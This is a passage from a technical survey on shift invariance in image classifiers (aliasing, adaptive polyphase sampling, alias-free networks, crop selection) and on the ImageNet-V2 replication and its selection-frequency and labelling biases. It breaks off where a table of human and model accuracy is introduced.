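The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. Zhang applies it to max-pooling by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and then sampling. For the row above, the samples become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted version, so both now average 0.75.

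### How a nonlinearity undoes the blur

Between convolutions, a network applies a nonlinear function to each value separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, usually after the network has added or subtracted a learned constant. Azulay and Weiss use two impulses, one step apart, to show that ReLU can remove the equality that blurring achieved. In their example, the network blurs with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, keeps every second value, subtracts five and applies ReLU.

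| Step | First signal | Its sum | Second signal | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Sampled by two | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| ReLU(*x* − 5) | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

Up to the third row, the two signals have the same total, spread differently over the samples. ReLU then removes everything below the threshold, and only the second signal has a value above it. The printed paper gives the last sum as 6 instead of 1, apparently because it leaves out the subtraction, but the sums differ either way.

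A better blur does not solve the problem. With the ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the Nyquist limit and none below it, the first signal becomes a single 1 after sampling. The second has two central values of about 0.64, with smaller positive and negative values on either side. Both add up to exactly 1, but if the network subtracts 0.8 and applies ReLU, 0.2 remains of the first signal and nothing of the second. A network with blurring may still be invariant in practice, but that depends on the constants and weights it learns.

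Some nonlinear functions don't have this effect. If the network squares the values in the ideal-filter example, both signals still add up to 1. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, state a theorem that extends this to all higher whole-number powers. The theorem is too broad, because cubing the same two signals gives sums of 1 and 0.5. Cubing creates higher frequencies than squaring, and the samples are too far apart to capture them. Polynomials are still easier to handle than ReLU because they raise the highest frequency only by a known factor, so a network can compensate by sampling more finely first.

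Azulay and Weiss also measured how networks lose invariance with depth. They fitted a separate classifier to the output of each of many intermediate layers in trained networks. A one-pixel shift changed the label for fewer than 5% of pictures when the classifier used early layers, and for more when it used deeper ones. The theory predicts this, since each stage adds subsampling and nonlinear steps.

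### Patches, position codes and attention

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which subsample only once but very coarsely. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and convert each patch into a list of numbers called a token. For patches of that size, this is a convolution with a stride of 16. When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so every token changes. Only a shift by a whole number of patches moves the tokens without altering them.

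Next, the transformer adds position codes. Without them, it would treat its tokens as an unordered set and could not tell a face from its rearranged parts. An absolute code adds a fixed list of numbers for each place in the grid, so a token that moves receives a different code. A relative code depends only on the distance between two tokens. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) states that some relative codes preserve equivariance for shifts by whole patches, while *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) lists relative codes among the parts that break it. The disagreement probably concerns the edges, because in a cyclic shift, a patch that reappears on the opposite side has new distances to most of the others.

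The tokens then exchange information through attention. For each token, the network computes a similarity to every other token, turns the similarities into weights with a function called softmax, and takes a weighted average. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each similarity and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to one. In matrix form, with three linear transformations *Q*, *K* and *V* of the tokens and *d* the number of columns in *K*, attention computes

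$$\text{softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)V$$

*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* describes self-attention as equivariant, whereas Michaeli and Soudry treat it as a fault. Each view is correct for a different kind of shift. When the picture moves by exactly one patch, each token is compared with the same tokens as before, so the outputs move with the picture. If it moves by one pixel, the tokens change, and softmax distorts the resulting changes in their similarities, much as ReLU distorted the two impulses.

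Some transformers save computation by letting tokens interact only within small windows. The windows form another grid, so a shift that is not a multiple of the window size changes which tokens interact.

### Training on well-framed pictures

A network can be insensitive to shifts even if its architecture allows sensitivity. Training could in principle produce smooth filters whose responses survive subsampling, and the usual training procedure seems to encourage this. It takes a new random crop of each image every time the image is used, so the network is as likely to train on a given crop as on the same crop shifted by one pixel.

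Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches a network less invariance than it appears to. Training rewards correct answers on the training pictures, and a network can get those right by being invariant only for similar pictures. ImageNet pictures are framed very similarly. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in the photographs of Tibetan terriers, they found that nearly all were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Their statistical tests across the ImageNet categories showed that objects cluster in certain positions and sizes, which they call the photographer's bias.

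The bias would explain why the networks changed more labels when the embedded photograph shrank from about 220 to 100 pixels, since photographers rarely leave an object that small. Azulay and Weiss tested this explanation more directly by scoring how typical each of 1,000 pictures was. They compared the features that ResNet50 computed just before its final layer with those of every training picture, and averaged the correlation over the ten closest matches. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while the same dog at a distance among other objects scores low. As described in the previous section, one-pixel shifts rarely changed the labels of typical pictures but often changed those of atypical ones. Three different networks showed nearly the same pattern, as expected if the cause was the training pictures they shared.

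But unusual pictures are also harder to classify, and a network with low confidence can change its answer after any small disturbance. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence when classifying a picture predicted how often other networks changed their labels for it, although apparently less well than typicality did. The correlation alone doesn't show whether labels change because a picture is unfamiliar or because it is hard to classify.

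Their experiments on CIFAR-10 separate the two causes better because the training varied while the test pictures stayed the same. They trained one ResNet50 without any shifting or resizing, one on pictures shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and cropped. Each kind of extra training reduced sensitivity to one-pixel shifts mainly at the sizes it covered. They also trained a small network without subsampling and tested it on shrunken pictures of sizes absent from its training. It was perfectly invariant to shifts at every size, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with subsampling. Subsampling therefore makes a network sensitive to shifts, and training hides that sensitivity on pictures like those used in training.

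Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large pictures. Zhang puts the extra computation in VGG at 4 times for the second block of layers and 256 times for the fifth. The other remedies are meant to give the same benefit while keeping the stride.

### Blurring before each subsampling step

Zhang inserted a fixed blur before most of the subsampling steps in several standard networks and retrained them on ImageNet. He measured consistency as how often a network gave the same label to two randomly shifted crops of the same picture, where the crops can be many pixels apart. With the strongest of three blurs, consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3% for ResNet50 and from 85.1% to 88.3% for the smaller ResNet18. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0% for ResNet50 and from 69.7% to 71.4% for ResNet18. The accuracy gain was unexpected because blurring removes information. Zhang suggests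 that the blur keeps the network from fitting accidental detail in the training pictures. In his timing test on CIFAR-10, an even wider blur slowed VGG by only 12%.

In another experiment, Zhang made the blur trainable. Accuracy held, but consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training objective did not favor a wide blur, so this result supports the view that networks do not automatically learn invariance that extends beyond the training pictures. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) also uses a learned blur, but varies it with the picture's content so that it can smooth some regions more than others.

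Blurring alone removes only part of the problem, as the ReLU example suggests. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels for photographs embedded at an unfamiliar size, and up to 20% for the least typical crops. Lee and colleagues found that blurring removed or weakened the grid pattern but hardly changed the effect of larger movements. A simple classifier using the blurred ResNet50's features could still identify with 99% accuracy whether an object was in the left or right half of the picture, as it could with the ordinary version.

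### Choosing the sampling grid from the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić avoid the conflict between blurring and ReLU by changing which values the network keeps. With a stride of two, sampling can start on an even or odd row and an even or odd column, which gives four possible grids. An ordinary network always uses the same one. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the sum of squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. A cyclic shift only exchanges the pixels among the four grids, so the method selects the same set of values. The layer's output is therefore identical apart from a possible shift, and this remains true after ReLU, which maps equal values to equal values.

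A ResNet-18 with this change was 100% consistent on ImageNet under random cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, compared with 80.4% for the ordinary version and 87.9% for the strongest blur. Its accuracy was 67.1%, up from 64.9% for the ordinary version. But none of these networks had trained on shifted pictures, and on CIFAR-10 the gain in accuracy nearly disappeared when the ordinary network was trained on them. Choosing the grid increased the time per picture from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds.

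Adaptive sampling also allows a clean test of the two causes, because its invariance does not come from training. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, which made them unfamiliar to every network. Consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for an ordinary network trained on shifted pictures, and from 98.2% to 89.2% for one with blurring. With adaptive sampling, consistency was 100% even before training, and it stayed there on the upside-down pictures. Accuracy on those pictures was only about 45%, so the network's consistent answers were often wrong.

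*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) keeps the guarantee but trains the rule that picks the grid. Shifman and Weiss list ImageNet accuracy of 69.1% for the trained rule and 67.6% for the original. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that when the input moves, the sampled output moves by an amount that depends on which grid the rule picks. An object detector, which has to report where things are, must therefore also record that choice.

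The same idea works for transformers. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) describes a network that tries every position of the patch grid on the picture and picks one by a rule that shifts do not affect. The network then does the same for the attention windows. All these guarantees cover only cyclic shifts by whole pixels. If the picture moves by half a pixel, the camera records new values between the old ones, and none of the original grids contains them.

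### Networks without aliasing

To handle fractional shifts, a network has to satisfy the Nyquist condition at every step. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) introduces a convolutional network that does so. Before each nonlinear function, the network interpolates extra values between the existing ones so that they can represent the high frequencies the function creates. It then filters out those frequencies and returns to the original spacing. The function is a polynomial, so the number of extra values needed is known in advance. The network is provably invariant to cyclic shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel.

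Michaeli and Soudry carried this over to transformers. They started from XCiT, a transformer with an unusual form of attention, and replaced its subsampling, activation and normalisation steps with versions that avoid or greatly reduce aliasing. They also dropped the position codes, which in a separate test turned out to be unnecessary for accuracy. Instead of comparing tokens with each other, XCiT compares channels, where a channel is one number from each token, laid out over the picture. The general form is

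$$Q\, f(K^{\top} V)$$

where *f* can be any function of the table *K*ᵀ*V*. Each entry of the table multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products. When the picture moves, both channels move together, and the sum stays the same for the same reason that a global average does. This also holds for fractions of a pixel, as long as the channels contain no frequencies above the Nyquist limit. The table is therefore invariant, *Q* moves with the picture, and so does their product. Softmax does no harm here because it acts on numbers that no longer depend on position.

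Michaeli and Soudry trained three versions of XCiT on ImageNet: the standard model, a version with adaptive polyphase sampling, and the alias-free version. They measured consistency under random cyclic shifts and worst-case accuracy over 169 positions, up to six steps in each direction. Each step was either a whole pixel or half a pixel. The figures are for the larger of their two model sizes and are in percent, except for training time, which is for eight GPUs.

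| XCiT-Small version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 |

The ordinary version has the channel-based attention and still loses 11 points in the worst case, so the loss must come from the other components. Adaptive sampling removes this loss completely for whole-pixel shifts but only partly for half-pixel shifts, as the theory predicts. Half-pixel shifts are an easy test for adaptive sampling, because any two half-pixel positions differ by a whole number of pixels and so get the same answer. Michaeli and Soudry expect it to do worse on other fractions.

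The alias-free version falls slightly short of 100% consistency because it keeps GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In the smaller model, replacing GELU with polynomials raised consistency for half-pixel shifts from 98.4% to 99.6% but lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Michaeli and Soudry judged the loss of accuracy too large and gave up the mathematical guarantee.

The redesign hardly affects accuracy on ImageNet, but training takes seven times as long. Most of the extra time goes into converting between pixels and frequencies, which current graphics processors are poorly optimised for. On smaller datasets, the effect on accuracy depends on the starting weights. When Michaeli and Soudry trained the larger model from scratch on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories, the alias-free version scored 83.4% and the ordinary one 85.3%. When they started from the ImageNet models, the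 alias-free version was marginally ahead.

### Why cyclic guarantees fail for a moving camera

Every proof so far relies on the shifted picture containing the same information as the original. A camera-like shift breaks this assumption because one strip leaves the picture and another enters. In adaptive sampling, a single new pixel can change which grid the network keeps. With a stride of two, the row 3 1 3 4 splits into two grids. One holds 3 and 3, whose squares add up to 18, and the other holds 1 and 4, whose squares add up to 17, so the network keeps 3 and 3. A cyclic shift gives 4 3 1 3, and the network still keeps 3 and 3. If the camera turns instead, the 4 leaves and a 6 enters, giving 6 3 1 3. The network then keeps 6 and 1, whose squares add up to 37, and continues with a different half of the row.

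Differences at the edge also spread, because each convolution mixes neighbouring values and a changed column therefore affects a wider strip after every layer. Chaman and Dokmanić note that this can destroy invariance even in a network without subsampling. When they tested their networks on CIFAR-10 with shifted crops and ordinary zero padding, the consistency of ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling was 95.1% instead of 100%. ResNet-18 with a strong blur and no adaptive sampling did equally well, and the ordinary network reached 90.8%.

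Shifman and Weiss found a similar partial benefit for the alias-free convolutional network. A random one-pixel camera-like shift changed its label for 1.0% of pictures, and the worst such shift changed it for 2.7%, compared with 3.9% and 10.2% for ConvNeXt-T, a network of similar size. Under the stricter retrieval test, the worst one-pixel shift still changed the closest match for 10% of pictures. The network was also less accurate than ConvNeXt-T on the same 1,000 pictures, at 74.9% against 78.3%. Michaeli and Soudry report that their alias-free transformer had the highest worst-case accuracy of the transformers they compared under camera-like shifts of up to six pixels. The redesigns therefore help with real camera movement, but the proofs don't cover it.

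No network design can guarantee that a useful classifier will never change its answer after a one-pixel shift. If a photograph of a dog is placed beside a photograph of a bus, a window can slide from the first to the second one pixel at a time, as if a camera were moving slightly at each step. A classifier that never changed its answer after such a step would have to give the dog and the bus the same label. A useful classifier must therefore change its answer somewhere along the way, and the best it can do is change rarely and only when the content of the window justifies it.

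### Selecting a consistent crop

Shifman and Weiss therefore guarantee only that the output is unlikely to change. Their method, robust inference by crop selection, changes only the network's input. It scores every possible crop of *k* by *k* pixels in a picture of *n* by *n* pixels and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the picture shifts by one pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, in slightly different places. As long as the same crop scores highest, the classifier receives identical input and gives the same answer.

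The score does not have to find the object. In one version, the program multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, adds up the result and keeps the remainder after a division. The bound assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. Along each side there are *m* = *n* − *k* + 1 possible positions. If the picture may move by up to Δ pixels in any direction, all the shifted versions together contain (*m* + 2Δ)² different crops, of which (*m* − 2Δ)² appear in every version. If the overall winner is among the shared crops, no allowed shift can change the input to the classifier. Therefore

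$$P(\text{some shift changes the answer}) \le 1 - \left(\frac{m - 2\Delta}{m + 2\Delta}\right)^2$$

With 224-pixel pictures and 140-pixel crops, *m* is 85, and a one-pixel shift can change the answer for at most 9.0% of pictures. For a single random shift, Δ replaces 2Δ in the fraction, and the limit is 4.6%. The bound weakens quickly for larger shifts, and at nine pixels it allows the answer to change for 58% of pictures in the worst case.

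Measured rates are much lower than the bound because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops. The table shows the results, in percent, for the random scoring pattern on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Label changed by worst one-pixel shift, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 78.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
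| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 67.8 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy loss of about one point, which roughly fits DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but the two ConvNeXt models lost about five points. Larger crops would reduce the loss and weaken the bound. The method needs no retraining and adds little computation, since scoring a crop takes one multiplication per pixel value and the network still runs only once. Shifman and Weiss also describe a version for cyclic shifts, in which crops may wrap around the edges. The available crops are then always the same, so consistency is 100% for whole-pixel shifts. DINOv2's accuracy with this version was 83.9%.

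For a vehicle, the method has drawbacks that these figures do not measure. A crop of 140 by 140 pixels contains only 39% of the picture, and because the score is random, the crop may leave out a pedestrian near the edge. When a one-pixel shift changes which crop scores highest, the new crop can come from anywhere in the picture, so the classifier's input may jump by dozens of pixels.

The guarantee also requires the overlapping pixels to keep exactly the same values after the movement. They do when a program cuts two crops from one stored photograph. In successive frames from a real camera, however, sensor noise changes the values slightly, and the scene rarely moves by a whole number of pixels. A score based on the remainder after a division can change a lot when pixel values change slightly. Shifman and Weiss's other scoring pattern, which favours blobs of a certain size, should be steadier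 because it varies smoothly with the pixel values, but the bound does not cover noise for either pattern.

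## ImageNet-V2: collecting a test set again by the same recipe

A one-pixel shift only alters an existing picture, but a classifier in use has to label pictures it has never been tested on. The closest laboratory equivalent is a fresh test set collected in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built one for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* If the statistical argument for held-out test sets held for ImageNet, every classifier would score about the same on both sets. Instead, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, and researchers still disagree about how much of that drop is due to the classifiers.

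### Building the new test set

Recht and colleagues recreated the validation set, not the training set. Nearly all validation pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Researchers had also spent years tuning their models on this set, so testing the models on new pictures collected the same way should reveal whether they had been fitted to its quirks.

Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for each category name and its synonyms, limiting the search to photographs taken and uploaded in the year from 11 July 2012, the day after the final release of that year's ImageNet data. They avoided the original period because the ImageNet team might already have selected the good pictures from it, and near-copies of old pictures could have slipped in. The drawback was that what people photograph might have changed since then. For categories with too few usable pictures, they extended the search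 to a second year and tried other search words. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking may rely on a classifier trained on ImageNet, which would favour pictures that such classifiers already recognise. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

Many of these pictures did not show the right object. Recht and colleagues, like the ImageNet team, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check them. A worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one category and clicked every picture that showed an example of that category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who clicked it is called its selection frequency.

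Recht and colleagues could not rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012, and the ImageNet team had not published the exact level of agreement it required. They therefore mixed at least six old validation pictures, unmarked, into every grid to measure how often present-day workers selected them (their selection frequency). For each category, they then drew ten new pictures with a similar distribution of selection frequencies. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. They also removed near-duplicates and checked the labels by hand. Most later papers use the name ImageNet-V2 for the resulting set of 10,000 pictures.

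### The drop, and why overfitting is an unlikely cause

The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent for five of the models Recht and colleagues tested. Fisher vectors are a method from before neural networks became standard, AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and PNASNet was the best model available in 2018.

| Model | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
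| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

With five guesses allowed per image, PNASNet's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The best entries in the yearly competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues equate the loss with about five years of progress. They also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set and found accuracy drops of 3 to 15 percentage points.

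To look for the cause, they split the difference into three parts. *L* stands for a model's error rate, *S* and *S*′ for the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ for the two larger populations of pictures from which these sets are samples:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

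The adaptivity gap is the amount by which years of tuning on *S* inflate a model's accuracy there. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is the random error from choosing 10,000 new pictures.

The drop is too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 pictures, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two.

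Recht and colleagues found that newer models kept their gains on the new images. In general, each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and AlexNet, which researchers had far less time to tune, lost more accuracy than PNASNet. This is evidence against adaptivity, the popular suspicion that researchers had been fitting their models to the old images. If they had, the latest models should have benefited most, and their gains should have partly disappeared on the new images. As Recht and colleagues concede, a milder kind of overfitting could still have inflated every score by the same amount. That seems unlikely to mean much here, because the inflation would have to be as large for AlexNet as for models built six years later.

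Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set so much did so little damage. Researchers mostly pay attention to a result only when it clearly beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the individual test pictures. The models they compare are also fairly similar, so there may be few chances to pick one that happens to suit the test set. The experiment doesn't favour either explanation. The distribution gap remains as the explanation for the drop in accuracy, meaning that the new pictures are harder despite the effort to match them to the old ones.

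### Three test sets from the same candidates

Recht and colleagues showed how easily such a gap can arise by drawing two more test sets from the same candidates. Threshold0.7 contains ten pictures per category, drawn at random from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. TopImages contains the ten pictures in each category with the highest selection frequency. They called the set described above MatchedFrequency.

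| Set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets come from the same website and the same years, and people checked the labels in each. But average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest, which is about as large as the range of accuracy across all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. With a threshold somewhere between those in the second and third rows, classifiers would have appeared to generalise perfectly.

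In the same experiment, the original validation pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71, lower than in any of the new sets. If selection frequency measures how easy a picture is, MatchedFrequency should have been very slightly easier than the original, but accuracy on it was nearly 12 points lower. Either the new pictures are hard in some way that the workers' selections don't capture, or the measured frequencies are misleading.

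### How noisy votes bias the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the selection frequencies are misleading. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture, and choosing pictures by a rough estimate introduces bias even if the estimate is right on average.

They explain this with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and looks in pile B for coins that match those in pile A. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads all ten times, so a large enough pile will contain some matches. No analysis of those ten flips can distinguish the matched coins from the rigged ones, but in another ten flips the matched coins would average about five heads each.

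The old validation pictures resemble pile A because they had already passed a strict selection. The Flickr candidates resemble pile B because many of them are poor. A candidate with seven votes out of ten is therefore more likely than an old picture with the same score to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simplified model in which the candidates' true selection frequencies *s* follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. The old pictures follow the same curve with α + 1 in place of α, which shifts it towards higher values. For α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 0.5 for the candidates and 0.6 for the old pictures. By Bayes' rule, a candidate with seven votes out of ten has an expected true frequency of 9/14, or 0.64, and an old picture with seven votes has 10/15, or 0.67.

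To match the two groups, the experimenter keeps a candidate with *k* votes more often the more common *k* votes are among old pictures than among candidates. For these curves, the chance of keeping it is proportional to α + *k*. A picture with true frequency *s* gets *ns* votes from *n* workers on average, so its overall chance is proportional to α + *ns*. The term *ns* favours good pictures in exactly the right proportion and reproduces the distribution of the old set. The constant α admits pictures regardless of quality and reproduces the unfiltered pool. The new set is therefore a mixture:

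$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{old}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With ten workers and α = β = 2, 10/14 of the new set, or 71%, follows the intended distribution, and the other 4/14 follows the distribution of the raw candidates. The true frequencies in the new set average 0.57, although the recorded votes average exactly 0.60. With 40 workers, the share following the intended distribution would rise to 40/44, but only an infinite number of workers would remove the bias. Real candidates may not follow a beta distribution, so the model illustrates the direction of the bias but not its size.

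### Measuring the selection frequencies again

A second round of votes can expose the bias if nobody used those votes to choose the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues collected such votes from 40 workers per picture, mixing old and new pictures in the same grids. On average, workers selected the old pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, so the new set's apparent lead of two points became a deficit of 4.5 points.

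Both averages also rose a lot, which suggests that the two groups of workers behaved differently. Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much per grid and admitted only workers with a good record on earlier tasks. The workers could not tell old pictures from new, so a difference in their behavior should affect both sets about equally.

To test whether their result depended on the new workers, Engstrom and colleagues went back to the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected. When they repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause. They also matched pictures on half of the votes, checked the result against the other half, and found that the votes used for matching overstated the average selection frequency by two to three points.

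Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how classifiers would score if the new set had the same selection frequencies as the old one. Giving more weight to new pictures with high frequencies, as measured by the 40 workers, reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remains in that figure because 40 votes are still noisy, so they removed more of it in two ways. With the jackknife, a standard statistical technique, they left out one vote at a time, measured how the estimate changed with the number of votes, and extrapolated to get a gap of 4.6 points. They also used a more elaborate method that fits smooth curves to the unseen true frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency, while accounting for the voting noise. It gave a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

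On this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from a difference in selection frequency that the matching was supposed to prevent. The exact figure depends on the chosen curves, but Engstrom and colleagues varied them and report stable results. Some of the remaining 3.6 points could also be bias. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the calculation ignores this. The old pictures also passed two rounds of voting, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones passed only the second.

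The correction slightly weakens the case against overfitting. Each point gained on the old set now corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so the later models no longer have a clear advantage. They still show no sign of the disadvantage that overfitting would cause.

The classifiers still mislabelled those pictures. Engstrom and colleagues explain why the new set contains so many difficult pictures, which is a separate question from whether a good classifier should recognise them.

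### Pictures with several correct labels

Some answers scored as wrong are defensible. A photograph of a desk usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a mug, each of which has its own ImageNet category, but top-1 accuracy accepts only the official label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that models score much lower on pictures with several objects. In nearly a third of those pictures, the official label does not match what people consider the main object. If the new test set has more such pictures than the original, accuracy will fall even for a classifier that always names something in the picture.

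*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the drop in accuracy to the larger share of new pictures that have several correct labels. By its count, the share is about 48% for the new pictures and 16% for the old ones. The labels for the old pictures come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), which reassessed the validation set. Those for the new pictures come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which lists two valid labels for 23.85% of the pictures and more than two for 24.03%.

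They then scored 315 models on both sets. With the single official label, the models lost between 6 and 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, the loss ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one.

Different people relabelled the two sets, which seriously weakens the comparison because the number of labels per picture depends heavily on who assigns them. Published estimates of the share of old validation pictures with several labels include 16%, 18% and 30%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) mentions a study that found several labels on 40 to 60% of a subset of ImageNet. If the people who relabelled the new set accepted labels more readily, they would have raised every model's score on it and artificially closed part of the gap.

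Anzaku and colleagues report that one team examined both sets by the same procedure, using samples of 1,000 pictures from each. It found multiple labels on 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones, a far smaller difference than 16% against 48%. Even if a classifier scored 50 points lower on pictures with multiple labels, raising their share by 4.4 percentage points would lower its overall accuracy by only about two points.

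Anzaku and colleagues also devised a stricter measure, under which the loss shrinks to between 0 and 6 points. If a picture has three valid labels, for example, they check the model's three highest-ranked categories against all three. They then group the pictures by number of labels and average the groups with equal weight. This removes any effect of one set having more crowded pictures, but the measure is hard to interpret. As printed, the formula compares all 1,000 categories one by one, so a model that gives a single wrong answer would still score 99.8%. The paper lists scores of around 70% for artificial test pictures, so it must have used a different calculation. The results also can't be compared with an 11-point loss of ordinary accuracy, because the few pictures with five labels count as much as the many with one.

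The paper concludes that the networks do equally well or better on the new pictures on average. This conclusion is too strong, because the paper also finds that a difference remains between original and new pictures with the same number of labels. The more modest claim that official labels exaggerate the drop is well supported.

### Wrong labels

A label can also be wrong, so that a classifier's correct answer counts as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often this happens among the pictures that are hardest for classifiers. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels missed the same 726 of the 10,000 new pictures. According to the human relabelling that Anzaku and colleagues had used, 67% of those 726 have a wrong label. Guo also used two vision-language models as judges, which gave a lower estimate of 53% after a correction for their known error rates. By either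 estimate, someone who collects the pictures that every model misses, hoping for truly hard cases, will get mostly mislabeled ones.

Wrong labels are not clearly more common in the new set than in the old one, so there is no clear evidence that they also explain the drop. They make up 11.9% of the new set. For the old set, the figure is 15.7% according to the labels of Beyer and colleagues and 11.1% according to a newer relabelling.

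In Guo's figures, a single ResNet-50 misclassified 36.8% of the new pictures, and 27% of those errors were on pictures with a wrong label. The remaining errors, on correctly labelled pictures, amount to about 27% of the new set. On the old set, the network misclassified about 24% in total. It therefore does worse on the new pictures even if errors on wrongly labelled pictures are excluded from the new set's total but not from the old set's.

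Some of the failures are clearly real. Guo took the 2,061 new pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and kept the 265 that, according to the human relabelling, show only the labelled object. Thirty-six models that were not used to choose these pictures got 45% of them right, compared with 72% of the whole new set.

### Trained people on the same pictures

To judge whether the drop reflects badly on the classifiers, we need to compare them with people. The Mechanical Turk votes are a poor guide to human accuracy because the workers only confirmed or rejected one suggested category. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people do the classifiers' task, choosing among all 1,000 categories.

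The task is hard for people, mainly because the categories include 118 dog breeds, by their count. The five spent weeks training on old validation pictures and wrote a guide to the finer distinctions. While labelling, they could consult the guide and 100 training pictures per category. They labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures, shuffled together, and took a median of 26 seconds per picture. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label the reviewers had accepted for the picture. The same reviewers judged both sets by the same rules, which avoids the weakness in the comparison by Anzaku and colleagues.

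The table gives accuracy in percent. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best models of 2020, and FixRes was pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. The last two columns leave out all animals and other organisms.

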